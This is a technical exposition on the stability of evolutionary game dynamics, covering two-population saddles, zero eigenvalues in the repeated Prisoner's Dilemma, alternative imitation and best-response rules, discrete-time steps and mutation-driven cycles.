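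Now give two populations the same mixture, with APA shares z₁ and z₂. In each population, the gain from playing APA depends only on the other population's share:

dz₁/dt = z₁(1 − z₁)[(δ − p)/(1 + δ) − 2z₂]

dz₂/dt = z₂(1 − z₂)[(δ − p)/(1 + δ) − 2z₁].

The 2 × 2 Jacobian at the mixture is

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | −0.204 |
| z₂ | −0.204 | 0 |

and its eigenvalues are −0.204 and +0.204, so the mixture is a saddle. If both shares rise together, both fall back, as in one population. But if X has slightly more APA players than Y, PPA becomes the better strategy in Y and APA the better one in X, and the difference doubles about every 3.4 units of time. Populations near the mixture eventually separate, one into PPA and the other into APA. Two populations with exactly the same starting shares stay identical forever and behave like one.

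The payoff table, the strategies and the mixture are the same in both cases, so the analyst's decision about who meets whom determines the result. If each household plays a fraction w of its matches within its own population, the eigenvalue for the difference between the populations becomes 0.204 × (1 − 2w). This is negative when w is above 50%, so the mixture is stable again. Complete separation into PPA and APA is stable only if w is below 11.5%, since otherwise APA players meet each other too often. For w between 11.5% and 50%, the stable outcome is that one population plays only PPA and the other mixes the two strategies.

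### Mixed states of two-population games

The saddle is an example of a general result that no mixed state is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation when all payoffs come from matches between the two populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the full result, that a fixed point of such a game is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, which is always pure.

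At a state where both populations mix, all the strategies in use in X earn the same. Moving players between these strategies changes payoffs in Y but not in X. In the directions that keep each population's total at one, the Jacobian for the strategies in use therefore has the form

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | B |
| **Y** | C | 0 |

We write a disturbance as (u, v), where u is the part in X and v the part in Y. If (u, v) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then (u, −v) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −λ. The eigenvalues therefore come in opposite pairs, so their real parts can't all be negative. If any eigenvalue has a nonzero real part, then either it or its opposite has a positive real part, and the state is unstable.

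If all the real parts are zero, linearisation is inconclusive, and Hofbauer and Sigmund rely on another argument. After a change of speed that leaves the paths the same, the equations preserve volume in the region where every strategy is present. A set of nearby starting points can stretch or rotate, but it cannot shrink to a single point, so no fixed point there attracts everything around it. If only one population mixes, the fixed point also cannot attract everything around it, because every mixture of that population's strategies earns the same against an opponent that plays a single strategy, so other fixed points lie arbitrarily close to it.

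Matching pennies is an example without a positive eigenvalue. Players in X win 1 from players in Y if the two coins match, and lose 1 to them if they do not. When both populations play heads half the time, the eigenvalues are +i and −i. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, show that with two strategies in each population, a mixed state is always either a saddle or a centre, which the populations circle in closed loops. They also note that a centre can become asymptotically stable under a variant of the replicator equation that divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff.

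Reinhard Selten had reached a similar conclusion for evolutionarily stable strategies without using dynamics. His *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, first published in 1980) shows that these strategies must be pure if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder. Geritz (2011) proves in lecture notes that they must in fact be strict Nash equilibria. Suppose that owners could switch to another strategy that earns exactly as much against the resident intruders. Evolutionary stability would then require residents to do better than the newcomers in matches that involve newcomers. But newcomers differ from residents only when they are owners, and an owner never meets another owner, so they earn the same as residents in every match and selection does not remove them. In the one-population mixture of PPA and APA, by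 contrast, extra APA players do meet each other, and this reduces their share.

The result depends on members of the same population never being matched with each other. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, drew the payoffs of two-strategy games at random and calculated how often mixed states exist and are stable. With matches between populations only, 25% of the games had a state in which both populations mix, and none of these states was asymptotically stable. With matches within populations as well, 21.6% had one, and a quarter of those were stable. Simulations of a million games for each case agreed.

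### What this means for the determinant-and-trace checklist

Many applied papers study two or three groups, such as regulators, companies and users, that each choose between two options. These papers usually list the pure states and the mixed state, calculate the Jacobian at each, and call a state an evolutionarily stable strategy if it passes the stability test. With two groups, the test requires a negative trace and a positive determinant.

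If each group's payoffs depend only on what the other groups do, the trace at the mixed state is always zero, whatever the numbers in the model. *Open Data in the Digital Economy* (2025), a study with three groups, finds a trace of zero at its mixed state. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), which models regulators, AI companies and users, also uses the trace to exclude its mixed state. Neither result is specific to open data or misinformation, because both follow from leaving out interactions within each group. With two groups, the mixed state is a saddle if the determinant is negative and a centre if it is positive. Near a centre, the groups keep cycling instead of settling on one outcome.

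For the pure states, the procedure is correct but longer than necessary, since a state passes exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

The rule about the signs of the determinant and trace holds only for 2 × 2 matrices, so it can give the wrong answer when there are more than two options per group. In the electricity game with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the state (PPP, APA) has eigenvalues −2.1, −0.029, +0.3 and +0.3. Their sum (the trace) is −1.53 and their product (the determinant) is +0.005, so the state passes the checklist. But it is unstable, because players in Y would save 0.3 a day by switching from APA to PPP or PPA.

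*Open Data in the Digital Economy* credits the method to Daniel Friedman, whose *Evolutionary Games in Economics* (1991) studied which states are stable under a large class of dynamics. But Friedman found that evolutionarily stable strategies are less closely related to the resting points of the dynamics than Nash equilibria are, and Sandholm notes that he advised against treating evolutionary stability as a general guarantee of local stability. In two-population games without internal matches, evolutionary and asymptotic stability coincide, so confusing them is harmless. In one-population games they can differ, as Taylor and Jonker's three-strategy game showed, so a state that passes the Jacobian test there should be called asymptotically stable, not evolutionarily stable.

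The determinant and trace are more informative when a variable affects its own growth. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) tracks one population's strategy share together with the state of its environment. Members of the population interact with each other, so the trace at the mixed state depends on how the gain from a strategy changes as more of them use it, and can be nonzero. In this model, the determinant is negative wherever the mixed state exists, so that state is a saddle. With other payoffs, it could have been stable.

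## When an eigenvalue is zero

When the table includes ALLC, the GRIM state has a zero eigenvalue at every δ, so the linear test cannot classify it, however patient the players are. Repeated games often produce such zeros because any rule that cooperates until someone defects earns 3 against GRIM, whatever it would do after a defection.

### Drifting along a line of fixed points

In a population of only GRIM and ALLC players, everyone earns 3 and the shares do not change. Every mixture of the two is therefore a fixed point, and the mixtures form a line from all GRIM to all ALLC. Let g be the share of GRIM. A rare ALLD player earns T from each ALLC player and T(1 − δ) + δP from each GRIM player, so its eigenvalue is

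T − R − gδ(T − P).

At δ = 0.7 this is 2 − 2.8g, which changes sign at g = 5/7, or about 71%. In general, the critical share of GRIM is its minimum discount factor divided by the actual one, which is 1/(2δ) with the running payoffs. This share falls to 56% at δ = 0.9 but never below half, however patient the players are.

The replicator equation does not move a population along this line, but chance does in a finite population, and so do copying errors. Imitators see a player's moves but not the rule behind them, so someone who copies a GRIM player sees only cooperation and may end up playing ALLC. This change affects no one's payoff until a defector arrives.

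| Share of GRIM, the rest ALLC | Eigenvalue of ALLD | What a few ALLD players do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.8 | die out |
| 90% | −0.52 | die out |
| 60% | +0.32 | grow to 13% of the population, then die out |
| 40% | +0.88 | take over |

GRIM earns 0.7 from each ALLD player and ALLC earns nothing from them, so GRIM gains on ALLC as long as defectors are present. In the row that starts at 60% GRIM, the defectors exploit the ALLC players until GRIM is common enough to stop them. When the defectors are gone, 84% of the population plays GRIM.

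The outcome can be worked out exactly. Let s be the share of GRIM among the non-defectors and w the number of defectors per non-defector. Dividing the rate of change of w by that of s gives

0.7s(1 − s) dw/ds = 2 − 2.8s + (1 − 0.7s)w,

and w = (14s − 6)/3 is a solution. This path starts from the line of fixed points at s = 3/7 and ends at the unstable mixture of GRIM and ALLD, and it separates the populations that recover from those that end in universal defection. At δ = 0.7, cooperation therefore survives a few defectors as long as more than 43% of the population plays GRIM. Between 43% and 71% it survives only after an outbreak of defection.

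Small groups of defectors also slightly raise the share of GRIM when it is already high enough to resist them. At 90% GRIM, a group of ALLD players that starts at 1% of the population raises the share of GRIM by about 0.1 percentage points before it dies out. So how long cooperation lasts depends on whether defectors appear often enough to offset the drift.

The same sequence occurs in other models of cooperation. Sigmund and Brandt's *Der Gute, der Böse und der Diskriminator* covers repeated games and games in which players help others based on reputation. In both, defectors cannot invade a population of conditional cooperators, but unconditional cooperators can. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), the conditional cooperators also pay to punish defectors. Some populations in that model reach full cooperation, drift along the line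 towards ALLC and end in universal defection.

### Which claims of stability survive

Robert Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat is stable when the future matters enough. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy is stable, and that this casts doubt on several of his conclusions.

At δ = 0.7, a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent earns 1.99 against GRIM, so it cannot invade a GRIM population alone. But while a few such players are present, ALLC earns 2.1 from each of them and GRIM only 1.54, because GRIM defects forever after their first move. ALLC then gains on GRIM through selection as well as by chance. TFT has the same weakness, since it earns 2.06 from them, slightly less than ALLC.

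Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, re-examined the apparent contradiction and concluded that part of Axelrod's evolutionary story is false, but that conditional cooperators who retaliate do have an advantage in one specific sense. Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "stable". Definitions differ on whether a stable strategy must eliminate invaders or merely survive them, whether the invaders all use one strategy or several, and whether the result must hold under every rule by which better strategies spread or only under the replicator equation. Kuhn sets out four conditions, including Axelrod's and Maynard Smith's, that differ on these points and in what they require when an invader ties with the residents.

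| Condition | Extra requirement after a tie | What the condition guarantees | GRIM at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | none | survival is not guaranteed | passes |
| Maynard Smith | residents earn more from the invader than it earns from itself | eliminates any single invader, under every rule | fails |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | residents earn at least as much as the invader from every third strategy | survives any mixture of invaders, under every rule | fails |
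| Bendor and Swistak | residents earn at least as much from the invader as it earns from itself | survives any mixture of invaders, under the replicator equation | passes |

GRIM fails Maynard Smith's condition because GRIM and ALLC both earn 3 against ALLC. It fails Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition because ALLC earns more than GRIM against the strategy that opens with a defection. TFT has the same four results at this δ. If every strategy is allowed, no strategy can meet either of these two conditions.

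The last condition is also called neutral stability. As Bomze and Weibull note in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?* (1995), it implies Lyapunov stability under the replicator equation when payoffs come from pairwise matches. A GRIM population therefore stays close to its original state after a small disturbance, although it need not return to it. The implication can fail when payoffs don't come from pairwise matches, and Bomze and Weibull give an example in which even an evolutionarily stable strategy is not Lyapunov stable.

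Neutral stability gives little protection against a long series of disturbances, because each one can move the population a little further along the line and nothing brings it back. According to García and van Veelen, infinitely many strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are neutrally stable, but none of them can resist every indirect invasion.

### Ways to settle a zero

*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) studies a model in which strategies evolve together with their environment. The model's Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue where the environment is depleted, and the paper concludes that small disturbances in the corresponding direction do not change over time. That is right when the fixed points form a continuous set, as they do in that model and on the line between GRIM and ALLC. At an isolated fixed point, the higher-order terms determine whether such disturbances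 grow or shrink.

The most direct method is to keep those terms. At δ = 2/3, where alternators tie with TFT players, the full equation for the share y of alternators is

dy/dt = −0.2y²(1 − y),

where −0.2 is the gap between what alternators and TFT players earn from an alternator. The state is stable, but recovery is slow. The share of alternators takes about 500 units of time to fall from 1% to 0.5%, and about 1,000 more to halve again. With a negative eigenvalue, each halving would take the same time.

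With more strategies, one eigenvalue may be zero while the others are negative. The population settles quickly in the directions with negative eigenvalues, so the analyst can write its position in those directions as a function of its position in the slow one. Substituting this into the equation for the slow direction leaves an equation in one variable, and its lowest-order nonzero term determines whether the equilibrium is stable. For GRIM and ALLC there is no such term, because every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

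A Lyapunov function can still prove that the GRIM state is Lyapunov stable. One such function is the share of ALLD plus the ratio of ALLC to GRIM. This sum is zero when everyone plays GRIM and positive nearby. Close to the GRIM state, the share of ALLD falls, and the ratio never rises because GRIM earns at least as much as ALLC. The sum therefore cannot grow, so a population that starts near the GRIM state stays near it. The function does not prove that the population returns to the GRIM state, because the sum stays constant once the defectors are gone.

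The line as a whole does not attract all nearby populations, because defectors can invade wherever g is below 5/7. The part with g of at least 5/7 doesn't either, because its end touches other fixed points just outside it, and a population that starts at one of those stays there. Schlag applied this reasoning to all finite machines with a small payoff deduction per state. A set that attracts all nearby populations would have to contain the whole line, including look-alikes that never punish, and other strategies can exploit those. Universal defection is therefore the only pure state that belongs to such a set.

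Schlag then relaxed the requirement by considering only populations in which certain intruders are already present. Under this weaker definition, one cooperative strategy also belongs to a stable set when δ is close to 1 and the charge is small. This strategy defects against its own kind in the first round and cooperates from then on. The GRIM end of the line in the running example is stable in a similar sense. If a population near the part with g of at least 5/7 contains any ALLD players, it ends up on that part, because they first raise the share of GRIM and then disappear.

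### Mistakes that break the tie

The tie between GRIM and ALLC depends on nobody ever defecting. Suppose instead that every intended move goes wrong with a probability of 1%. Players then sometimes reach histories that contain a defection, and rules that respond differently earn different payoffs. At δ = 0.7 the eigenvalues become:

| Everyone plays | ALLD, no mistakes | ALLC, no mistakes | ALLD, 1% mistakes | ALLC, 1% mistakes |
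|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | −0.8 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.044 |
| TFT | −0.8 | 0 | −0.74 | +0.003 |

GRIM is now locally stable against both invaders. GRIM players defect forever after a mistake, so an ALLC player who keeps cooperating with them earns about 0 per round instead of about 1. TFT becomes unstable because δ is above 2/3, so forgiving a mistake, as ALLC does, earns more than punishing it.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the only best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. This condition is subgame perfection without ties, and GRIM meets it when δ is above 1/2 and mistakes are rare. Among strategies that remember just the last round, only three can be evolutionarily stable when mistakes are rare.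 ALLD is always stable, while GRIM and win-stay, lose-shift are stable for some payoffs.

A population with this kind of stability can return to equilibrium slowly and earn low payoffs. The eigenvalue of ALLC at the GRIM state is roughly proportional to the error rate, so a small group of ALLC players halves every 16 units of time with 1% mistakes and about every 150 units with 0.1%. GRIM players also earn less per round in long matches, because they never forgive and a single mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the match. With 1% mistakes, they earn 2.90 per round at δ = 0.7 but only 1.69 at δ = 0.99.

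The stability of cooperation also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares the two kinds of game. Without errors, the same strategies that remember one round can enforce cooperation in both. With rare errors, the results differ between the games. In the simultaneous game, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. In the alternating game, every stable cooperative strategy has to respond randomly to mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable.

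### How much forgiveness is safe

Irene Núñez Rodríguez and Armando Neves studied the effect of errors on generous players in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*. Their game has three strategies and no discounting. Generous players always cooperate after the opponent cooperates, and cooperate with probability q after the opponent defects. ALLD players always defect. Almost-TFT players copy the opponent's last move but occasionally do the opposite. If they copied perfectly and started by cooperating, they would tie with the generous players, and their eigenvalue in a generous population would be zero.

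The errors replace that zero with approximately

ε[(R − S) − (2R − S − T)/q],

where ε is the probability of defecting by mistake after the opponent cooperates. With the running payoffs this is ε(3 − 1/q). A single mistake starts the same sequence of gains of 2 and losses of 3 that an alternator gets from TFT, except that it ends when the generous partner forgives. The expected total is (3q − 1)/q, which is negative when q is below 1/3. The chance of retaliation, 1 − q, plays the role that δ played for the alternator, and has to exceed the same 2/3.

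ALLD's eigenvalue in a generous population is 4q − 2. With both kinds of error at 1%, the formulas of Núñez Rodríguez and Neves give these values:

| Forgiveness q | Eigenvalue of ALLD | Eigenvalue of almost-TFT | Everyone generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.020 | stable |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.0039 | stable |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.0045 | unstable |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.013 | unstable |

The exact limit at this error rate is q ≈ 0.34, and it approaches 1/3 as errors become rarer. Above this limit, almost-TFT players can spread a little by exploiting the generous players' forgiveness. At q = 0.4 the population settles at more than 99% generous players, because almost-TFT players earn only 2.25 from each other. Without discounting, the effect of a mistake between two of them lasts until the next mistake, so they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes. Their payoff stays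 at 2.25 however rare the errors are, as long as both kinds are equally common. With δ = 0.7 and 1% mistakes, two TFT players earn 2.97, and their payoff approaches 3 as mistakes disappear.

When q is well above 1/2, all three strategies can coexist at a mixed fixed point. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves found its eigenvalues too complicated to analyse in general, but their numerical results suggest that its stability depends on the sign of (P − S) − (T − R). The mixture attracts nearby populations when this is negative, as with the running payoffs, and repels them when it is positive. When it is zero, as in the donation game, the real parts of the eigenvalues appear to be zero and the population seems to circle the mixture in closed loops.

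### Purely imaginary eigenvalues

Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, found the same circling with ALLC, ALLD and TFT in the donation game. In their model the game has no discounting, and players make the wrong move with probability e. The mixed fixed point has equal shares of ALLC and ALLD, and its eigenvalues are

± i c√(1 − 2e)(b − c − 2be)/(2b).

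With b = 3, c = 1 and e = 0.01, the mixture contains 33% ALLC, 33% ALLD and 34% TFT. The eigenvalues are ±0.32i, so a disturbed population circles the mixture about once every 20 units of time. The real parts are zero, so the linear equation does not determine whether the loops slowly shrink or grow.

The duality in the paper's title is the time-reversal symmetry already seen in You and colleagues' model, and it holds exactly when there is no mutation. Suppose a path starts near the mixture, at a point where the shares of ALLC and ALLD are equal, and goes halfway round until they are equal again. Swapping ALLC and ALLD and running time backwards gives another path of the same equations, which joins the two ends of the first. Every path close to the mixture is therefore a closed loop, so the mixture is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

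A small amount of mutation breaks the symmetry. Baek and colleagues let a fraction μ of each strategy's offspring switch to one of the other two, with μ much smaller than e. The eigenvalues then acquire a real part of about

−μ(b − c)[(b − c)² + 2c²]/[4c(b − c − 2be)],

which is negative, so the mixture becomes locally stable. With the numbers above it is about −1.5μ. At μ = 0.0001, a disturbance takes roughly 4,500 units of time, or 230 turns, to halve. Mutation also moves the mixture slightly, towards more ALLC and less ALLD when c/b is below about a third.

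Universal defection remains stable in this model, so not every population converges to the mixture. Baek and colleagues simulated the model with b = 1, e = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001 from two starting points. With c = 0.8, both populations converged to the mixture. With c = 0.9, one ended near universal defection.

Because the real part is zero, small changes to the model can make it positive or negative. Baek and colleagues found no such symmetry when they simulated the same strategies in a finite population. Mutation does not always stabilize the dynamics either. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), it causes lasting cycles.

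## Whether the verdict survives a different rule of change

The replicator equation is one of many rules for how a population might respond to payoffs. People may imitate differently, consider strategies that nobody around them uses, change in discrete steps or make copying errors. A strict Nash equilibrium remains stable under most of these rules, but the verdict is less robust for some mixtures and when an eigenvalue is zero.

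### Other ways to imitate

The earlier imitation rule made the chance of switching proportional to the gap in payoff. People might instead ignore small gaps and react strongly to large ones. An imitative dynamic is any rule of the form

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢGᵢ(x),

in which a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate G, and the shares keep adding up to one. The replicator equation is the case Gᵢ = fᵢ − f̄.

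Cressman's *Local stability of smooth selection dynamics for normal form games* (1997), as Sandholm presents it, shows that these rules have nearly the same Jacobian at a Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian still splits into a block for used strategies and a block for absent ones. An absent strategy's eigenvalue is its growth rate Gⱼ, which has the same sign as its payoff minus the average payoff. Within a mixture, the eigenvalues are the replicator equation's, multiplied by a nonnegative constant.

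If the chance of switching is proportional to the square of the payoff gap, the eigenvalue of ALLD in a GRIM population at δ = 0.7 becomes −0.8² = −0.64. It still changes sign at δ = 1/2, and the other minimum discount factors don't change either. The eigenvalue of ALLC remains zero, since imitators don't switch when payoffs are equal.

The constant is zero for this rule at any mixture. In the hawk-dove game, the payoff gap between hawks and doves is proportional to the distance from the mixture, so the growth rate is proportional to the square of that distance and its slope there is zero. The mixture is still stable, but the Jacobian cannot prove it. Stability can also differ between imitation rules when the replicator eigenvalues have zero real parts. That is why dividing growth rates by the average payoff could stabilise the centre that Dubey and colleagues studied.

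### Comparing strategies directly

Members who know what each strategy would earn can switch without copying anyone. Under the Smith rule, they consider another strategy at random and switch at a rate proportional to its advantage over their own. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) rule, the rate is proportional to its advantage over the population's average payoff. Under the best-response rule, they always switch to the strategy that currently earns most. Under all three rules, a strategy that nobody uses can spread if it would earn enough.

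Each rule removes a small share y of ALLD players from a GRIM population at δ = 0.7, but at very different speeds.

| Rule | Rate of change of y near zero | Time for y to fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | −0.8y | 0.9 |
| Smith | −0.8y | 0.9 |
| BNN | −0.8y² | 126 |
| Best response | −y | 0.7 |

Under BNN, GRIM's advantage over the average shrinks as the defectors disappear, so the eigenvalue is zero even though the state is stable. Under the best-response rule, the share of defectors shrinks at the same rate at every δ above 1/2. The halving times in earlier sections therefore apply only to the replicator equation.

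Under other rules of change, the Jacobian often does not exist. For example, in the single population of households, the Smith rule is not differentiable at the mixture of 11.5% APA and 88.5% PPA. When APA is rarer than that, all the PPA players can switch to it, and the slope is −1.77. When APA is more common, only the APA players can switch away, and the slope is −0.23. The best-response rule is worse behaved, because it allows several directions of movement when strategies tie.

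Sandholm uses Lyapunov functions instead. For the Smith rule, the function adds up the squares of the payoff gains available to members who might switch, and it falls to zero at equilibrium. The proof requires a regular evolutionarily stable state, in which every absent strategy earns strictly less than the strategies in use. Among the strategies in use, those that gain players must also lose payoff relative to those that lose players, which is the earlier condition for mixtures.

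The Lyapunov function may rise while strategies absent from the equilibrium are still dying out. Sandholm therefore adds a multiple of those strategies' total population share, which falls fast enough to offset the rise. This proves that a regular evolutionarily stable state is asymptotically stable under the best-response rule and under broad families of rules that include Smith and BNN.

This covers the household mixture, but not the mixture in Zeeman's game, which fails the second condition. The Zeeman mixture is stable under the replicator equation because its eigenvalues are negative, and Cressman's result extends that stability to other imitation rules unless the constant is zero. The negative eigenvalues don't guarantee stability under the rules in this subsection. It is not known whether Sandholm's theorem extends to evolutionarily stable states that are not regular, except in games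 with two strategies.

A much weaker condition is enough to make a strict equilibrium stable. *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2012) requires only that, near the equilibrium, the correlation between strategies' growth rates and payoffs stays above some positive number whenever the population is moving. The equilibrium is then Lyapunov stable, and also asymptotically stable if no other fixed point lies nearby.

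The equilibrium strategy may even lose players for a while. In a TFT population at δ = 0.7, ALLD earns 0.8 less than TFT and the alternator earns 0.059 less. Sandholm's Lyapunov function is the average shortfall, 0.8 times the share of ALLD plus 0.059 times the share of alternators. This average still falls if ten TFT players switch to alternating for every ALLD player who does. Once no ALLD players are left, it can fall only if alternators switch to TFT, so the population has to return to TFT.

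The theorem also holds for several populations, with the condition applied to each separately. The two households' turn-taking is therefore stable when p < δ even if one population imitates and the other uses the Smith rule. Russell and colleagues find that every stable sequence of moves in the game with restarts is a strict Nash equilibrium, so the theorem covers these sequences too.

When ALLC is available, GRIM's stability depends on the rule of change. Under the replicator equation, the all-GRIM state is at least Lyapunov stable. Under the best-response rule, every member may switch to ALLC, because it is as good a reply as GRIM while nobody defects. The population can then move from 100% GRIM to 71%, where defectors can invade, without any copying errors or chance events.

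### Generations and time steps

Many animals and some simulated populations change all at once. If each member leaves offspring in proportion to its payoff and then dies, strategy j's share is multiplied by fⱼ/f̄ in every generation. A rare ALLD player among GRIM players has a multiplier of 2.2/3 = 0.73, so the share of defectors halves about every 2.2 generations. In general, a pure state i is stable if

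|aⱼᵢ/aᵢᵢ| < 1 for every absent strategy j.

When all payoffs are positive, this is the familiar condition aⱼᵢ < aᵢᵢ, so GRIM again needs δ > 1/2 to resist ALLD. The multiplier of ALLC is 3/3 = 1, which is inconclusive, like a zero eigenvalue.

The payoffs must be positive because they now count offspring. With years in prison as payoffs, GRIM players get −2 and a lone defector gets −2.8. The defector's payoff is 1.4 times theirs, which wrongly suggests that the defector spreads.

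Adding a constant background payoff w, for offspring that do not depend on the game, gives a multiplier of (2.2 + w)/(3 + w). With w = 10, the multiplier is 0.94 and halving takes 11 generations. With w = 100, halving takes 89 generations. The background payoff never changes the verdict, and the larger it is, the more closely the population follows the replicator equation.

Escobedo and Laruelle (2013), in *Emergence of cooperation in heterogeneous population*, replace only a fraction of the population at each step, which has the same effect as adding a background payoff. They study players who recognise their opponent's type but not their own. Every pure state has the same stability as in continuous time if the fraction is small enough to keep all shares between 0 and 1. In the prison example with only GRIM and ALLD, the lowest payoff is −4.3, so any fraction below 1/5.3, about 19%, is small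 enough. At 15%, the multiplier is 0.78 and defectors die out, as they do in continuous time.

How a population takes its steps matters more at mixtures. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three models that all approach the replicator equation as the step shrinks. In the paper's game, each of the two choices has a higher payoff when fewer people make it, so the replicator equation always leads to a mixture.

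- **Reproduction in generations.** The population reaches the mixture whatever the length of the step.
- **Imitation in steps.** A long step can make the population overshoot the mixture by more each time.
- **Exponential weights.** In this learning algorithm, a choice's share depends exponentially on its past payoffs. Long steps always make the mixture unstable, and they eventually cause chaos unless both choices offer the same gain to someone leaving the more crowded one.

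The limit for imitation follows from the eigenvalue. A step of length h multiplies a small disturbance by 1 + hλ, so for a negative λ the disturbance shrinks only if

h < 2/|λ|.

Suppose that 45% make the first choice at the mixture and the two gains add up to 1. Then λ = −0.45 × 0.55 ≈ −0.25, and the limit is 8.1. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos find a cycle of period three, which implies chaos, at a step of 12.5 for imitation and about 55 for exponential weights. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez also find chaos with two strategies in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011), whereas chaos in the continuous replicator equation requires at least four.

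These steps are too long for members who each make one comparison per step, because the largest payoff gap in the example is 0.55, and a switching probability of h times the gap would exceed 1 at any step h above 1.8. The result is more relevant to simulations and to learning algorithms, where the step is a learning rate.

Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate the replicator equation, adds h times the current rate of change at each step, so it has the same limit on h. For ALLD in a GRIM population at δ = 0.7, the limit is 2/0.8 = 2.5. With h = 3, a 1% share of defectors becomes −1.3%, then 2.0%, and the simulation diverges from a stable state. Steps above 1.25 produce negative shares. If the table contains discounted totals, the eigenvalue at δ = 0.99 is −196, and h must be below about 0.01.

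For complex eigenvalues a ± ib, the Euler step size h must be below 2|a|/(a² + b²), a stricter limit than 2/|λ|. For Zeeman's game the limit is 2, whereas 2/|λ| would give 3.5. For the mixture of ALLC, ALLD and TFT that Baek and colleagues stabilised with a mutation rate of 0.0001, it is only 0.003, so an Euler simulation with h = 0.01 would show the population spiralling away from a mixture it should approach.

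### Mutation

Imitators miscopy and offspring differ from their parents. The replicator–mutator equation allows for this:

dxᵢ/dt = x₁f₁Q₁ᵢ + x₂f₂Q₂ᵢ + … + xₙfₙQₙᵢ − xᵢf̄,

where Qⱼᵢ is the probability that the offspring of a player with strategy j plays strategy i. Without mutation, it reduces to the replicator equation.

With mutation, a pure state is usually no longer a fixed point, because its members keep producing other strategies. Suppose GRIM and ALLD are the only strategies, δ = 0.7, and each offspring switches to the other strategy with probability μ. A GRIM population produces defectors at rate 3μ, and selection removes them at rate 0.8y, where y is their share, so y settles at about 3.75μ. With μ = 1%, the exact share is 3.7%, and the eigenvalue there is −0.74, compared with −0.8 without mutation. Cooperation remains stable, but the population always includes some defectors.

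With several strategies, mutation moves the fixed point by approximately −J⁻¹m, where m lists the rates of change that mutation causes at the old fixed point. You et al. use this formula for their model. The closer the eigenvalues of J are to zero, the further a given amount of mutation moves the fixed point.

Mutation also shifts the ALLD equilibrium. As μ rises, this equilibrium and the unstable mixture move towards each other, and at about μ = 2% they merge and vanish. With slightly more mutation than that, every population ends up with about 92% GRIM players. These figures depend on the level of payoffs as well as the differences between them, because mutants appear in proportion to births. If every payoff were 10 higher, the share of defectors in a GRIM population would be about 16μ instead of 3.75μ.

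Mutation also makes the zero eigenvalue of ALLC negative. Suppose that GRIM, ALLD and ALLC players each produce each of the other two strategies with probability μ. Mutation moves the population towards equal shares of GRIM and ALLC, but it also supplies defectors, against whom GRIM earns more than ALLC. When μ is small, the two effects balance at about 79% GRIM and 21% ALLC among the cooperators, whatever the value of μ. One stable cooperative state replaces the line of fixed points, and the zero eigenvalue becomes roughly −36μ. At μ = 0.0001, a disturbance along the old line takes nearly 200 units of time to halve.

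The balance depends on which mutations occur. If the only mutation is from GRIM to ALLC, nothing replenishes the defectors, and the share of GRIM falls below the 71% needed to resist them.

### Cycles and chaos

Danielle Toupo, David Rand and Steven Strogatz studied one-way mutations like this in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players use ALLD, ALLC or TFT with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game is long enough that the opening move does not affect payoffs. TFT players lose a small payoff k for keeping track of their opponent. Without mutation, ALLC displaces TFT, and ALLD then displaces ALLC and takes over.

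When one strategy sometimes mutates into another, the population can instead settle into a cycle that runs from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. Toupo and colleagues found stable cycles for all six possible one-way mutations, even at arbitrarily small values of μ and k. Most players cooperate for much of the cycle, and defectors appear only in brief spikes.

The Jacobian shows where these cycles begin. Suppose that ALLD players produce ALLC players with probability μ, and that k = 0.04. At μ = 0.08, there is a fixed point with 8% ALLD, 41% TFT and 51% ALLC. Its eigenvalues are about +0.006 ± 0.17i, so it is unstable, and nearby populations spiral out to a stable cycle. At μ = 0.12, the fixed point has 14% ALLD and its eigenvalues have a real part of −0.003, so the population settles there. When a cooperative fixed point is unstable, cooperation may therefore rise and fall around it indefinitely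 rather than disappear.

In the cases with one-way mutation that Toupo and colleagues describe in detail, a state at or near universal defection remains stable alongside the cycle, so where a population ends up still depends on its starting shares. When every strategy can mutate into every other, that state vanishes for a range of μ and k, and almost every population in that range ends in the cycle.

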